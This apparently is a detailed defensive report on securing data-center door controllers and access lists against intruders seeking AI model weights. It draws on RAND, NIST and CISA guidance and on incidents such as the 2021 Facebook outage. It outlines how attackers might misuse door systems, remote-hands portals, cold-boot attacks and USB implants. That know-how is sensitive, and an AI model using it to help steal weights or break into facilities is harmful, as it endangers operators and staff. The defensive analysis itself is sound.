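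According to NIST's catalog of security controls, a mantrap can be fully automated or rely partly on guards. In an automated mantrap, an intruder who has taken over the door controller may be able to open both doors. If a guard has to release the inner door with a separate switch, the intruder can open only the outer one.

Colocation data centers rent space to many customers. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade body, reports that some sites with several tenants have had to install "reader farms" because their access control readers cannot work together. If several tenants' systems can each release the same outer door, an attacker needs to compromise only the weakest system to open it. The cages inside may still be safe if each tenant's system opens only that tenant's cage.

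### Somebody to walk through

Whoever walks through the door risks arrest, which may help to explain the lack of known burglaries.

According to RAND, if a site is easy to break into, a capable group can anonymously hire local criminals to do it, with almost no risk to itself. Controlling the doors makes a site easier to enter, so the group could hire less skilled people.

Intruders have entered buildings to tamper with or steal computers. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed devices that recorded keystrokes to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Thieves overpowered the guard at a Chicago data center and stole server equipment in the fourth break-in there in two years.

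Both cases support the idea that someone will take the risk, but they also show that hacking the doors may be unnecessary, since one group used a disguise and the other used force. Almost 12% of more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches involved some physical element, but RAND warns that its source may define "physical" differently. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people break in.

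### Guards, cameras and inner barriers

A well-run facility has several ways to catch a stranger who gets through a door. In the areas that Thiergart and colleagues most want to protect, two authorized people must be present at all times, and everyone else needs a continuous escort. Motion sensors cover the space. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved locked containers. Running servers cannot go into a safe, so the five-minute limit seems to apply.

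Five minutes is enough time to plug in a small device, but not to copy a large model. The limit also helps only if an alarm sounds, and an intruder who has altered the access list may enter with a badge the system accepts without setting one off. The two-person rule is more useful here, because a colleague in the room can ask who the stranger is.

Cameras may also be less useful than the plans suggest. Data center operators told the Security Industry Association about face-recognition cameras mounted 18 feet high. They also described specifications that placed license-plate readers at angles from which they could not read plates, and data centers that opened before their perimeter systems worked. These complaints do not show how common such faults are, and the association's members may benefit from better-funded security projects. Still, the complaints are a reason to test each barrier on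 site.

A lone intruder at a carefully guarded facility is most likely to fail at this stage. Success becomes more likely if the attack on the door system also disables the alarms and cameras.

### How one server can defeat three layers

Suppose an intruder has to get past a locked door, an alarm and a camera that a guard is watching. Each layer fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail. The chance that all three fail is:

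0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that one server controls all three. An attacker compromises it one time in twenty and can then unlock the door, silence the alarm and replace the camera's picture. The other nineteen times, the layers work as before. The total chance of failure is:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

The facility has the same three layers, but they are now 51 times as likely to fail together. Almost all of the risk comes from the server, so improving the individual layers makes little difference.

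| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers on one shared server | 5.1% |
| Four layers on one shared server | 5.0% |
| Three layers on a shared server that attackers compromise half as often | 2.6% |
| Two layers on the shared server and one separate | 0.6% |

These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever the shared server is much more likely to fail than the separate layers are to all fail at once. Adding a fourth layer to the shared server barely reduces the chance of a complete failure, while moving one of the original three off it cuts that chance by a factor of more than eight.

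Independence therefore matters in RAND's levels, which call for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Eight independent layers that each failed one time in ten would all fail once in 100 million attempts. If all eight relied on the server in the example, the chance of them all failing would still be about 5%. A UniFi console that manages both doors and cameras is an obvious shared system, but layers can also fail together because they share an administrator's account, a network or a maintenance contractor.

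The attacker's skill is another common cause of failure across layers. Suppose nine out of ten intruders are amateurs who defeat any given layer 1% of the time, and the tenth is an expert who defeats it 91% of the time. On average, each layer still fails one time in ten. But the expert gets through all three layers about 75% of the time, so the overall chance of a breach is about 7.5%, even with no shared server. A facility's record against ordinary trespassers may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would hold up against a state.

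### What the Facebook outage did to doors

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went offline for several hours. Facebook (2021) explained that a command intended to check capacity during routine maintenance had instead disconnected all of its data centers from one another. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, then became unreachable. Engineers lost many of their internal tools and the backup network they would normally have used for repairs, so some had to travel to the data centers.

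A New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished said some employees could not enter buildings and conference rooms because their digital badges had stopped working. It also said that security engineers could not get to server areas and that an internal memo listed security systems among the tools that had failed.

Heath (2021), in *Locked out and totally down*, incorrectly reported for The Verge that Facebook had used an angle grinder to reach its server cages, then withdrew the claim. Bakker (2021), in *Disaster Recovery Process*, quoted a correction saying that physical security made it hard for the team to get in, but that they did not need a saw or grinder. Communications of the ACM reported that engineers could not gain physical access to the data centers. That can only have been true for a time, because Facebook says its engineers had to work on the servers in person before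 they could restore the network.

Facebook does not mention badges in its own account. It says the data centers are hard to get into by design, and that activating the procedures for letting people in took extra time. So there is good evidence that badges failed at offices, but it is unclear whether any data center door failed. Nobody reported that a door opened for a stranger, and the cause was a mistake, not an attack.

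One network failure took down Facebook's services and stopped some of its office badges from working at the same time. Many controllers can keep admitting people without a server, so the affected doors probably depended on something the outage had cut off. In a mailing list post the next day, *FB Outage AAR I*, Ogg (2021) argued that the tools for entering a building should not be on the same network as the service, but acknowledged having limited knowledge of Facebook's setup.

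An attacker could exploit this kind of dependence without sending anyone inside. Taking a facility offline and locking its doors would keep out the engineers who could repair it. RAND also warns that attackers might deliberately disrupt an important service in the hope that staff will bypass security in their hurry to restore it. A guard might, for example, prop open a server-room door for the repair team. Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery.

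### Stolen logins at Asian data centers

Bloomberg's *Hackers Scored Corporate Giants’ Logins for Data Centers* (February 2023) reported that hackers had obtained logins for the customer-support websites of two large data center operators, GDS in Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC) in Singapore. The theft affected about 2,000 of their customers. Resecurity, the security company that investigated it, published more detail in *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations* (2023), which does not name the operators.

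At the operator whose case Resecurity reported to the Chinese authorities, the intruder probably got in through a helpdesk system connected to other software. The intruder took a list of security cameras and, by Resecurity's estimate, more than 2,000 records, including references to identity cards, which the operator probably used to verify its clients. The intruder also took over an internal email account that staff used to register visitors.

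That account is the closest thing in this case to an access list. An intruder might use it to learn which of a customer's employees visit the building, or perhaps to register a false visitor. Resecurity suggests that the account could have been useful for espionage, but does not report that anyone registered or admitted an impostor.

The Singapore operator lost a database that Resecurity thinks held 1,210 customer records. In January 2023, Resecurity also found signs that someone had tried to enter the portals of ten customers. The portals had functions for access permission, moving equipment and "remote hands", a service in which data center staff work on a customer's machines on request. If staff trusted a request made with a stolen login, the attacker might get an honest technician to do the physical work.

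STT GDC (2023) rejected this kind of concern, saying that its customer portals had "no bearing whatsoever on the physical security of our data centres". It said that other companies hosted the portals in the cloud, with no connection to the data centers' infrastructure, and that customers used them mainly to make requests such as booking a delivery. It also said it had found no unauthorized access or data loss.

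The statement's claim that a portal login could not unlock a door electronically is convincing. "No bearing whatsoever" is harder to accept, because a delivery brings a person and a box to the building. Whether a false booking would work depends on how carefully staff check it. The statement was also not made on behalf of GDS, so it does not establish what happened to the visitor-registration account that Resecurity reported to the Chinese authorities.

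No door is known to have opened because of these thefts. But the first case shows how a single helpdesk break-in can expose information about cameras, visitors and identity checks, which a facility might have treated as separate layers of security.

### What an intruder gains by being inside

A hacked door is more useful for stealing model weights from a facility that has cut or restricted its outside connections than from an ordinary data center. Someone who can hack a door system may also be able to hack the computers behind the door. If the weights are on a machine with an internet connection, a thief can try to copy them from another country, and entering the building adds danger for little benefit.

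#### Stolen drives and disk encryption

Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and the facility limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second. Sending them out over the network would take more than 18 days, which gives the operator time to notice, but a drive that holds them fits in a pocket. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit of this kind on outgoing data, with encrypted drives for larger transfers. Such limits make theft over the network harder, which makes theft in person relatively more attractive.

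Disk encryption protects against the easiest form of that theft, pulling out a drive and leaving, because the weights are unreadable without a key stored elsewhere, such as in a separate key-management system. Taking the whole server may not help either if it has to request the key from another machine at startup. The thief has a better chance if the key is inside the server and the server unlocks itself.

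A running machine is harder to protect because it has to decrypt the weights to use them. RAND describes a cold-boot attack, in which the attacker freezes a computer's memory with liquid nitrogen so that it keeps its contents, restarts the machine with special software, and extracts the keys. AI chips are similarly exposed because they hold unencrypted data while they compute. Thiergart and colleagues write that the commercial threat models for these chips exclude physical attacks.

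RAND concludes that encryption alone is not enough to stop an attacker with physical access, because the attacker can leave a device that records a password when a legitimate user next logs in. With encryption, the attacker has to tamper with a working machine instead of carrying away a drive, which takes more skill and usually more time. Copying the two terabytes on site at one gigabyte per second would take about 33 minutes, far longer than the five-minute alarm response.

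Encryption does nothing to protect the hardware's resale value. For an ordinary thief, the servers may be worth more than the data.

#### Implants and isolated machines

Installing a hidden device takes less time than copying a model. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a concealed chip that lets an attacker control a computer remotely, and an $80 USB drive that types commands like a keyboard. RAND's security levels include inspections because they may find such devices.

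An implant also has to communicate, which in an ordinary data center it might do by radio or over the building's own network. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires shielding that blocks radio signals and bans all wireless devices in the most sensitive areas. An implant there might be able to sabotage a machine, but the intruder might have to return to collect any data.

Physical presence seems most valuable when the target machine has no outside connection, because the intruder can connect to it directly. However, malicious software can also reach such a machine if an employee unknowingly plugs in an infected USB drive. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET that found 17 families of malicious software that had used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years.

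An intruder can learn some secrets without connecting to any system. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to the methods that make AI systems better, and points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Researchers' offices have many more screens worth reading than a server hall does, and the office doors may be less well protected.

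#### Sabotage

A person inside can cause downtime by damaging cooling or power equipment. Trackforce's *AI Runs on Physical Infrastructure. Is Anyone Protecting It?* puts the average cost of unplanned downtime at more than $14,000 a minute, though Trackforce serves the security industry and so has an interest in a high estimate.

Sabotage is the weakest reason to hack a door, because there are many ways to disrupt a data center without entering it. In March 2026, drones hit Amazon data centers in the Middle East and caused temporary outages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Facebook took all of its data centers offline with one mistaken command. Entering is more useful to a saboteur if the damage has to be precise or look like an accident.

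These possibilities make entry most worthwhile for a state that wants to plant a device or reach an isolated machine. But Facebook's engineers found the hardware difficult to modify even with authorized physical access, and an intruder in a hurry would have the same difficulty.

### Facility standards since 2024

In 2024, RAND described SL5 as out of reach, but two later projects have tried to make it practical. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to let AI companies reach it by 2028 or 2029, and adapts US government rules for rooms that hold classified information. Sensitive areas would have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, with no windows unless safety codes require them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design that RAND says companies can build today with proven technology. The design covers only facilities that run finished models, and RAND accepts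 that fixed software and restricted physical access would limit its use.

A strict standard could still leave the door system exposed. The draft's added guidance on devices that must prove their identity mentions AI chips but not door controllers, so a facility could follow it and still run an expensive mantrap from a controller that accepts commands from any machine. Other rules may well forbid this, since the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and relies on existing standards for much of the rest.

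Other work is at an earlier stage or less specific to AI:

- The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures — Part 6* (2024) assigns the spaces in any data center to protection classes and sets levels of access control.
- The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that facilities for training the most advanced models need separate treatment, because they concentrate so much value and attract both states and insiders.
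- A July 2026 workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards.
- NIST has also drafted guidance on AI data centers. A law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, quotes its call for several layers of security and "sometimes physical air-gapping", meaning complete separation from other networks.
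- The Security Industry Association (2026) published 12 principles for data center security, which the chair of its advisory board called a foundation for more detailed guidance.

Several AI companies had promised stronger security for more capable models when RAND reviewed their commitments in 2024, but RAND found that their frameworks had not yet set out concrete measures. The SL5 draft acknowledges security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that the companies take the subject seriously. However, the draft states that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsement, and it commits neither company to building an SL5 facility.

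### Whether one team should run both kinds of security

An attack on a door controller concerns both the guards and the network staff, who often work in separate teams. Trackforce argues that the gap between them is partly organizational, because companies have treated physical security as a matter for building management. ICT, an access control manufacturer, calls for an integrated strategy across physical, network and operational security in a website article, *Cyber is hardened, physical is next* (2026). Both companies stand to gain if customers buy more connected systems, but GAO's 2014 findings on federal buildings showed that the problem they describe is real.

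A single team might have connected the lingering visitor with the unfamiliar device in the earlier guest-area example. It could also settle disagreements about repairs. The network staff may want to update a controller at once, while the guards worry that a failed update will leave a door stuck. If they work in separate teams, this disagreement may delay the update.

One argument against a merger is that the two fields require different skills. Someone who understands certificates may know little about fire exits, and an experienced guard may not know what a firewall does. If the head of a merged team comes from one field, the other may get less money and attention.

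Merging the teams can also create a common-cause failure. If one administrator can issue badges, delete camera footage and edit the network logs, a criminal who bribes that person or steals their password defeats all three layers. Separate teams make this harder because the criminal has to compromise two people. NIST's catalog recommends a similar principle, two-person control, for sensitive actions, and Thiergart and colleagues apply it to operations on the most valuable models.

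The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a company can share information without giving everyone the same powers. The SL5 draft does this for insider threats, with a program that coordinates physical, information and personnel security along with legal and human resources staff. The danger is that nobody feels responsible for the door controllers. A company can make one manager responsible for securing them while different people control the badges, cameras and logs.

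## Designing a door system that survives a network intrusion

Anyone responsible for a building's door controllers should assume that an intruder will eventually reach the controllers' network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide written with the FBI and three US government departments, starts from that assumption. Zero trust means that no machine gets access just because it is on the right network. The guide covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, including door systems.

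Most of the advice applies to such equipment in general, so applying it to doors takes some judgment. The guide also doesn't measure how much each defense reduces successful attacks. The evidence on doors comes from a few tests and from what researchers have seen in real buildings.

### Blocking commands from other machines

A firewall can let the management server contact the controllers and block every other machine. This stops an intruder on an office laptop from sending unlock commands to the controllers, even if they would carry them out. But two controllers on the same local network can usually communicate without going through a firewall, so the owner must also set the network switches to block that traffic, or give each area its own small network.

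NIST's guide SP 800-82 Revision 3 suggests making the rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic. A hijacked controller that can contact only its own server is of little use to a botnet operator.

Segmentation does not stop an intruder on the management server, because the firewall lets the server's commands through. It can also fail through mistakes. CISA warns that someone may bridge an isolated network, misconfigure it or write rules that permit too much, and tells owners to keep checking the barriers after they build them. Many owners seem not to have built any, judging by the installations Stockenreitner and Schober saw.

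The running cost is mostly staff time, since somebody has to update the rules whenever equipment changes. Some features may also stop working. For example, Software House's newer controllers communicate directly with others in their group to apply anti-passback, so a strict ban on traffic between controllers would probably break that feature.

Integrators still need remote access for maintenance. CISA strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only entry point for remote work and requires multi-factor authentication. The owner can record each session and admit the integrator only during an agreed maintenance window. An intruder could still get in through an infected laptop during that window, but would have less time and would be recorded.

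Door networks should be easier to monitor than office networks because, as NIST points out, traffic between this kind of equipment is more predictable. An unlock command from any address other than the server's is suspicious. NIST suggests starting with a monitor that only listens. Active scans can knock old devices offline.

### Certificates that state a role

Certificates protect the controllers when a firewall rule is wrong or an intruder is already behind the firewall. The dormakaba tests showed that checking only that a certificate is valid lets any controller command any other. Each certificate should therefore state a role, so that a controller's certificate lets it report events but not send commands.

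SEC Consult recommends a separate certificate authority for the door system. Its signing key should be kept off the management server, because an intruder who takes over the server could otherwise issue certificates that still work after the owner has cleaned it. CISA similarly advises keeping entirely separate account directories for the office and equipment networks, because attackers can use a shared directory to move between them.

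The main difficulty with secure protocols is upkeep. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes a CISA study based on interviews with operators in five sectors, including water and energy. Most found certificates difficult to deploy and maintain, and needed outside help. Upgrading a component to support secure communication could cost as much as the original component. Operators ran the equipment and security teams managed the certificates, but neither always had full responsibility for renewals. The same gap in responsibility could easily arise between the guards and IT staff who run a door system.

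Operators also feared that an expired certificate would block a critical message. If all of a building's certificates expired on the same night, the server could no longer cancel a stolen badge. Staggering the expiry dates limits the damage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises buyers to look for products in which certificates "fail loudly", so that staff notice the problem.

For most operational equipment, CISA considers signing messages more important than encrypting them, partly because a device can still read an unencrypted message after a certificate expires. Doors are a partial exception because their messages may contain card numbers and PINs. A reasonable compromise is to sign every message and encrypt those that contain secrets.

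Some older controllers cannot use certificates. An owner may be able to put a small gateway in front of each one to check the sender, but as Help Net Security notes, this does not protect traffic between the gateway and the controller. The two should therefore be in the same locked cabinet.

### Web pages, readers and product testing

CIRCL's record of a Mercury command injection flaw lists turning off the controller's web server as a workaround. Nobody can then log in to its web page remotely until somebody sets a physical switch on the board. This blocks attacks through the web page but not through services the controller still needs, and a technician may have to visit to change a setting. According to CISA, Dragos similarly tells owners of iSTAR Ultra controllers to turn off a feature called Pro Mode, whatever firmware they run.

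The best fingerprint reader for the unsecured side of a door is a model that connects only to its controller. If the reader has to use Ethernet, the owner can put it on a network where it can reach only one machine. A stranger who removes the reader could still attack that machine, so a tamper alarm is worth adding. Rewiring existing doors is expensive, but a separate network may need only new switch settings.

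Buyers can rarely check a controller's defenses themselves. NPSA's *Cyber Assurance of Physical Security Systems (CAPSS)* describes a UK scheme that does more than the functional tests used for the US approved list. Independent evaluators check that a product's protections against cyberattack, including its network security, logins and logging, exist and work. They also examine how the manufacturer develops the product. Approval lasts two years at a time, with a full re-evaluation after six years.

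The scheme's original 2015 standard relied heavily on physical measures such as locked boxes, while the current one aims to make the device itself trustworthy. Approval covers only the components the evaluators tested, and NPSA acknowledges that even the best product can be "deployed insecurely". NPSA also publishes a list of protections that sites can request from manufacturers if they cannot use approved products.

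### Protecting the access list

Three defenses make it harder to alter permissions unnoticed.

| Defense | What it stops or reveals | What it leaves open | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people approve each change | A bribed administrator, or an intruder with one stolen password | Edits made directly in the database | A second person's time, including at night |
| Comparison with personnel records | Invented people and restored former employees | Longer hours or a replaced fingerprint for a current employee | Somebody must investigate every mismatch |
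| Signed reference copy | Differences between approved and stored permissions | A false permission that somebody approved | Every change must go through the approval system |

If the door software enforces two-person approval, an intruder who can write to the database, as SEC Consult's researchers could on exos, can bypass it. The owner therefore also needs a reference copy on a different machine.

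Suppose a separate computer holds the approved permissions. When two managers approve a change, the computer updates the list and signs it with a key that never leaves that machine. Every night, a program verifies the signature, reads the permissions stored on the controllers, and calculates:

unapproved permissions = permissions on the controllers − approved permissions

If an intruder has given badge 3102 access to the server room, that permission appears in the result. Reversing the subtraction finds permissions that the intruder has deleted. The program should read the controllers as well as the server, because an intruder on the server could send it a list that hides the changes. A compromised controller could do the same, so the comparison is good evidence only about uncompromised controllers.

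A controller that rejected unsigned permissions would prevent the change instead of revealing it the next morning. Owners can add that check only if the manufacturer supports it. A small site could keep a copy of the permissions on paper or an offline disk, which an intruder on the network cannot edit, but staff would have to update it by hand.

Comparing badge records with personnel records also takes work. If 2,000 people hold badges and 1% of the records disagree for innocent reasons, such as late paperwork, the first check produces 20 mismatches. Investigating them at ten minutes each takes more than three hours.

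CISA recommends formally reviewing every configuration change and making a full backup immediately before and after it. This process works better for door timetables and alarm settings, which affect many people and seldom change, than for everyday badge requests. If badge requests take too long to approve, staff may start lending each other badges.

### Keeping records out of an intruder's reach

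The door system should immediately send each log entry to a separate computer. As Williams explains, the network request that begins the UniFi attack arrives before the intruder has any control, so a copy of the request's log entry sent elsewhere survives. Later evidence is less dependable, partly because UniFi OS did not log one service account's administrative commands.

CISA advises sending logs out of the equipment network without leaving a route back in. The strictest way is a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. An intruder on the log computer could not reach the doors through the diode. False entries would still pass through, and the log computer could not request an entry that failed to arrive. The owner also has to pay for storage and for people to read the alerts.

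The log computer can raise an alarm when a controller stops sending messages. That would reveal a crash or a clumsy attack, but not a program like Trellix's.

A door sensor that does not depend on the controller could reveal an opening that the controller did not record. The owner can fit a second contact in the door frame and connect it to a separate alarm panel. A rule could then raise an alarm if the door opens without an entry or exit record in the previous ten seconds. Two sensors that share one cable and power supply can fail together, and NIST warns that the power and communications behind cameras and sensors may need their own protection.

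False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose a door opens 400 times a day and the two records don't match 0.5% of the time, perhaps because somebody held the door for a colleague. That is two alarms a day from one door and 100 from 50 doors, which guards would soon ignore. It makes more sense to fit sensors only on the few doors that lead to the machines and require people to badge out at those doors.

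### Keys and manual procedures

A mechanical key lets guards open a door when the controller will not unlock it. But somebody can steal or copy the key, and the door system will not record who used it. The owner therefore needs a sealed key cabinet, regular counts and a record of who takes each key. Staff should also test the keys in the doors, because a cylinder that nobody has turned for years may not work.

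CISA advises organizations to review their incident plans at least quarterly and test them at least annually. A useful test for doors is to disconnect one controller and have staff admit people from a printed list for an hour. The plan should name who may order a disconnection. A disconnected controller keeps running any program that the intruder installed, and switching it off may unlock some doors and lock others, so guards need to know in advance how each door will respond.

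Emergency accounts for the door software should expire quickly and leave a record of their use, as CISA advises. They don't help if the intruder controls the software, so they cannot replace the keys.

Fire safety limits what guards can do. NIST writes that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." A guard who chains a hacked door shut keeps the intruder out but may trap people inside. The controller also shouldn't be the only thing that lets people leave. According to CISA, the iSTAR board that operates the lock relays also reads exit buttons and fire alarm signals. An intruder with root access might be able to interfere with those functions, although CISA doesn't report anyone doing so. The mechanical inside handles and direct fire alarm wiring described earlier don't depend on the controller.

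### A server hall with a second release

In one possible design, a server hall sits behind two doors. The building's main door system, A, controls the outer door. The inner door opens only when both A and a second system, B, release it. B has its own hardware, network, accounts and administrators. Before releasing the door, B's operator looks at the person on camera and checks a list of expected visits.

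The inner door has a fail-secure electric strike. An electrician puts the two relays one after the other in the same circuit, so that current flows only if both are closed:

inner door unlocked = A's relay closed AND B's relay closed

The same wiring would be a serious mistake with a magnetic lock, because either relay alone could cut the current and unlock the door. A magnetic lock needs two parallel paths for its current, so that it releases only when both relays open, and the fire alarm must cut both paths. With either type of lock, the wiring should be inside the hall or in a cabinet that only B's staff can open, so that someone in the space between the doors can't tamper with it.

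Now suppose an attacker gains root on A's outer controller, which also operates A's relay on the inner door.

| What the attacker tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Open the outer door | Succeeds. A's log may show nothing, but B's separate sensor registers the opening |
| Open the inner door | Fails, because B's relay stays open |
| Tell B that A has approved a badge | The request may look normal, so B's operator must notice that the face or the visit is wrong |
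| Collect card data that passes through A | Probably succeeds, but does not operate B's relay |
| Hold A's relay on the inner door closed | Succeeds, so the door now depends on B alone |
| Keep everyone out of the hall | Succeeds, even for people B approves, until a guard uses a key |

If the attacker holds A's relay closed, an accomplice could wait between the doors and follow a technician in when B's operator releases the inner door. A camera covering the whole space gives the operator a chance to see the accomplice. B's staff can also test for a relay held closed by releasing the inner door when nobody has presented a badge to A. If the door opens, something is wrong with A. The tests should be at irregular times, since an attacker who knew the schedule could let the relay open just before each one.

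The design fails if A and B share a weakness, such as a controller board, an administrator's password or an integrator's laptop that connects to both. A shared screen for the guards is safe only if A cannot use it to send commands to B.

Industry has long separated safety systems from ordinary controls. NIST describes safety systems in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities that have their own sensors, logic and switches, so that a failure in the ordinary controls does not disable them. Some modern versions are connected to the ordinary controls to share information. This experience supports separation, but these systems mainly protect against accidents, whereas an attacker will look for whatever the two systems share.

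The second release is expensive if a person operates it. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. It also makes lockouts more likely. If A and B each fail independently 1% of the time, the inner door will refuse authorized people about 2% of the time:

1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

That may be a reasonable price for a hall that holds valuable model weights, but probably not for an ordinary equipment room.

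### Removing an intruder

Suppose B's sensor records an opening that is missing from A's log, and investigators find a hidden program on the outer controller. Installing the latest firmware would fix the flaw but might leave the program in place. It would not change stolen passwords or remove badges the intruder had added.

Williams advises treating a UniFi console as compromised and replacing every secret on it if attackers could have reached it before the update. If there is reason to believe somebody actually broke in, Williams advises rebuilding the console from a known-good image. The same distinction makes sense for other door systems, whose secrets may include the following:

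| Secret | What an intruder could do with a copy | How to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Key that signs login sessions | Log in as any user | Create a new key and restart the software |
| Administrator and database passwords | Return and edit permissions | Change them and end all open sessions |
| Private keys of the server and controllers | Impersonate those machines | Issue new certificates and make every device reject the old ones |
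| Wi-Fi, VPN and cloud access secrets | Return to the network or manage the system from outside | Replace them on every system that uses them |
| PINs and card keys | Copy or use employees' credentials | Set new PINs and issue new cards |

Williams recommends starting the replacement of secrets with the session key. If the certificate authority's signing key was exposed, the owner also needs a new authority. New secrets are no safer than the old ones on a machine the intruder still controls, so the owner has to rebuild that machine before replacing any secrets.

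Controllers are harder to rebuild than servers. A controller that passes its startup check may still be compromised. On older iSTAR Ultra firmware, for example, the check skipped parts of the software. CISA suggests using engineering software to compare a backup with the code on the device, but a compromised controller might return a false copy, so swapping in a spare is safer. CISA also recommends keeping standby equipment and licensed software on site. The license matters because a panel can be hard to update without it, as Trellix found with a second-hand one.

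A sensible order of work would be:

1. Post guards with keys at the affected doors, then disconnect the controllers and server from the network.
2. Copy the logs and, where possible, the contents of memory before restarting anything.
3. Rebuild the server from a trusted image and install all updates while it is still disconnected.
4. Replace the suspect controllers, or reload their firmware completely.
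5. Issue new secrets.
6. Recheck the permissions, then reconnect one area at a time.

At this stage, a backup from last week may contain the intruder's badge, and one from three months ago will restore access for everyone who has left since then. Restoring either one may also bring back the flawed software. The owner can use a backup to save typing, but should not treat its permissions as approved.

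The safest way to recheck permissions is to start with an empty access list and restore each person's access only after a manager approves it. Staff should confirm the person's job or contract, the number on the card they carry, and the doors and hours they need. If the system uses fingerprints, the person should enroll again in front of a guard, because a fingerprint record replaced by an intruder looks like any other. Door schedules, alarm settings and administrator accounts need the same check.

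Rechecking 1,200 cardholders at three minutes each takes 60 hours of work. If only 60 of them need the server hall, staff can recheck that group first and reopen the hall to them after three hours. Guards can use a printed staff list to admit everyone else to the offices until they have been rechecked.
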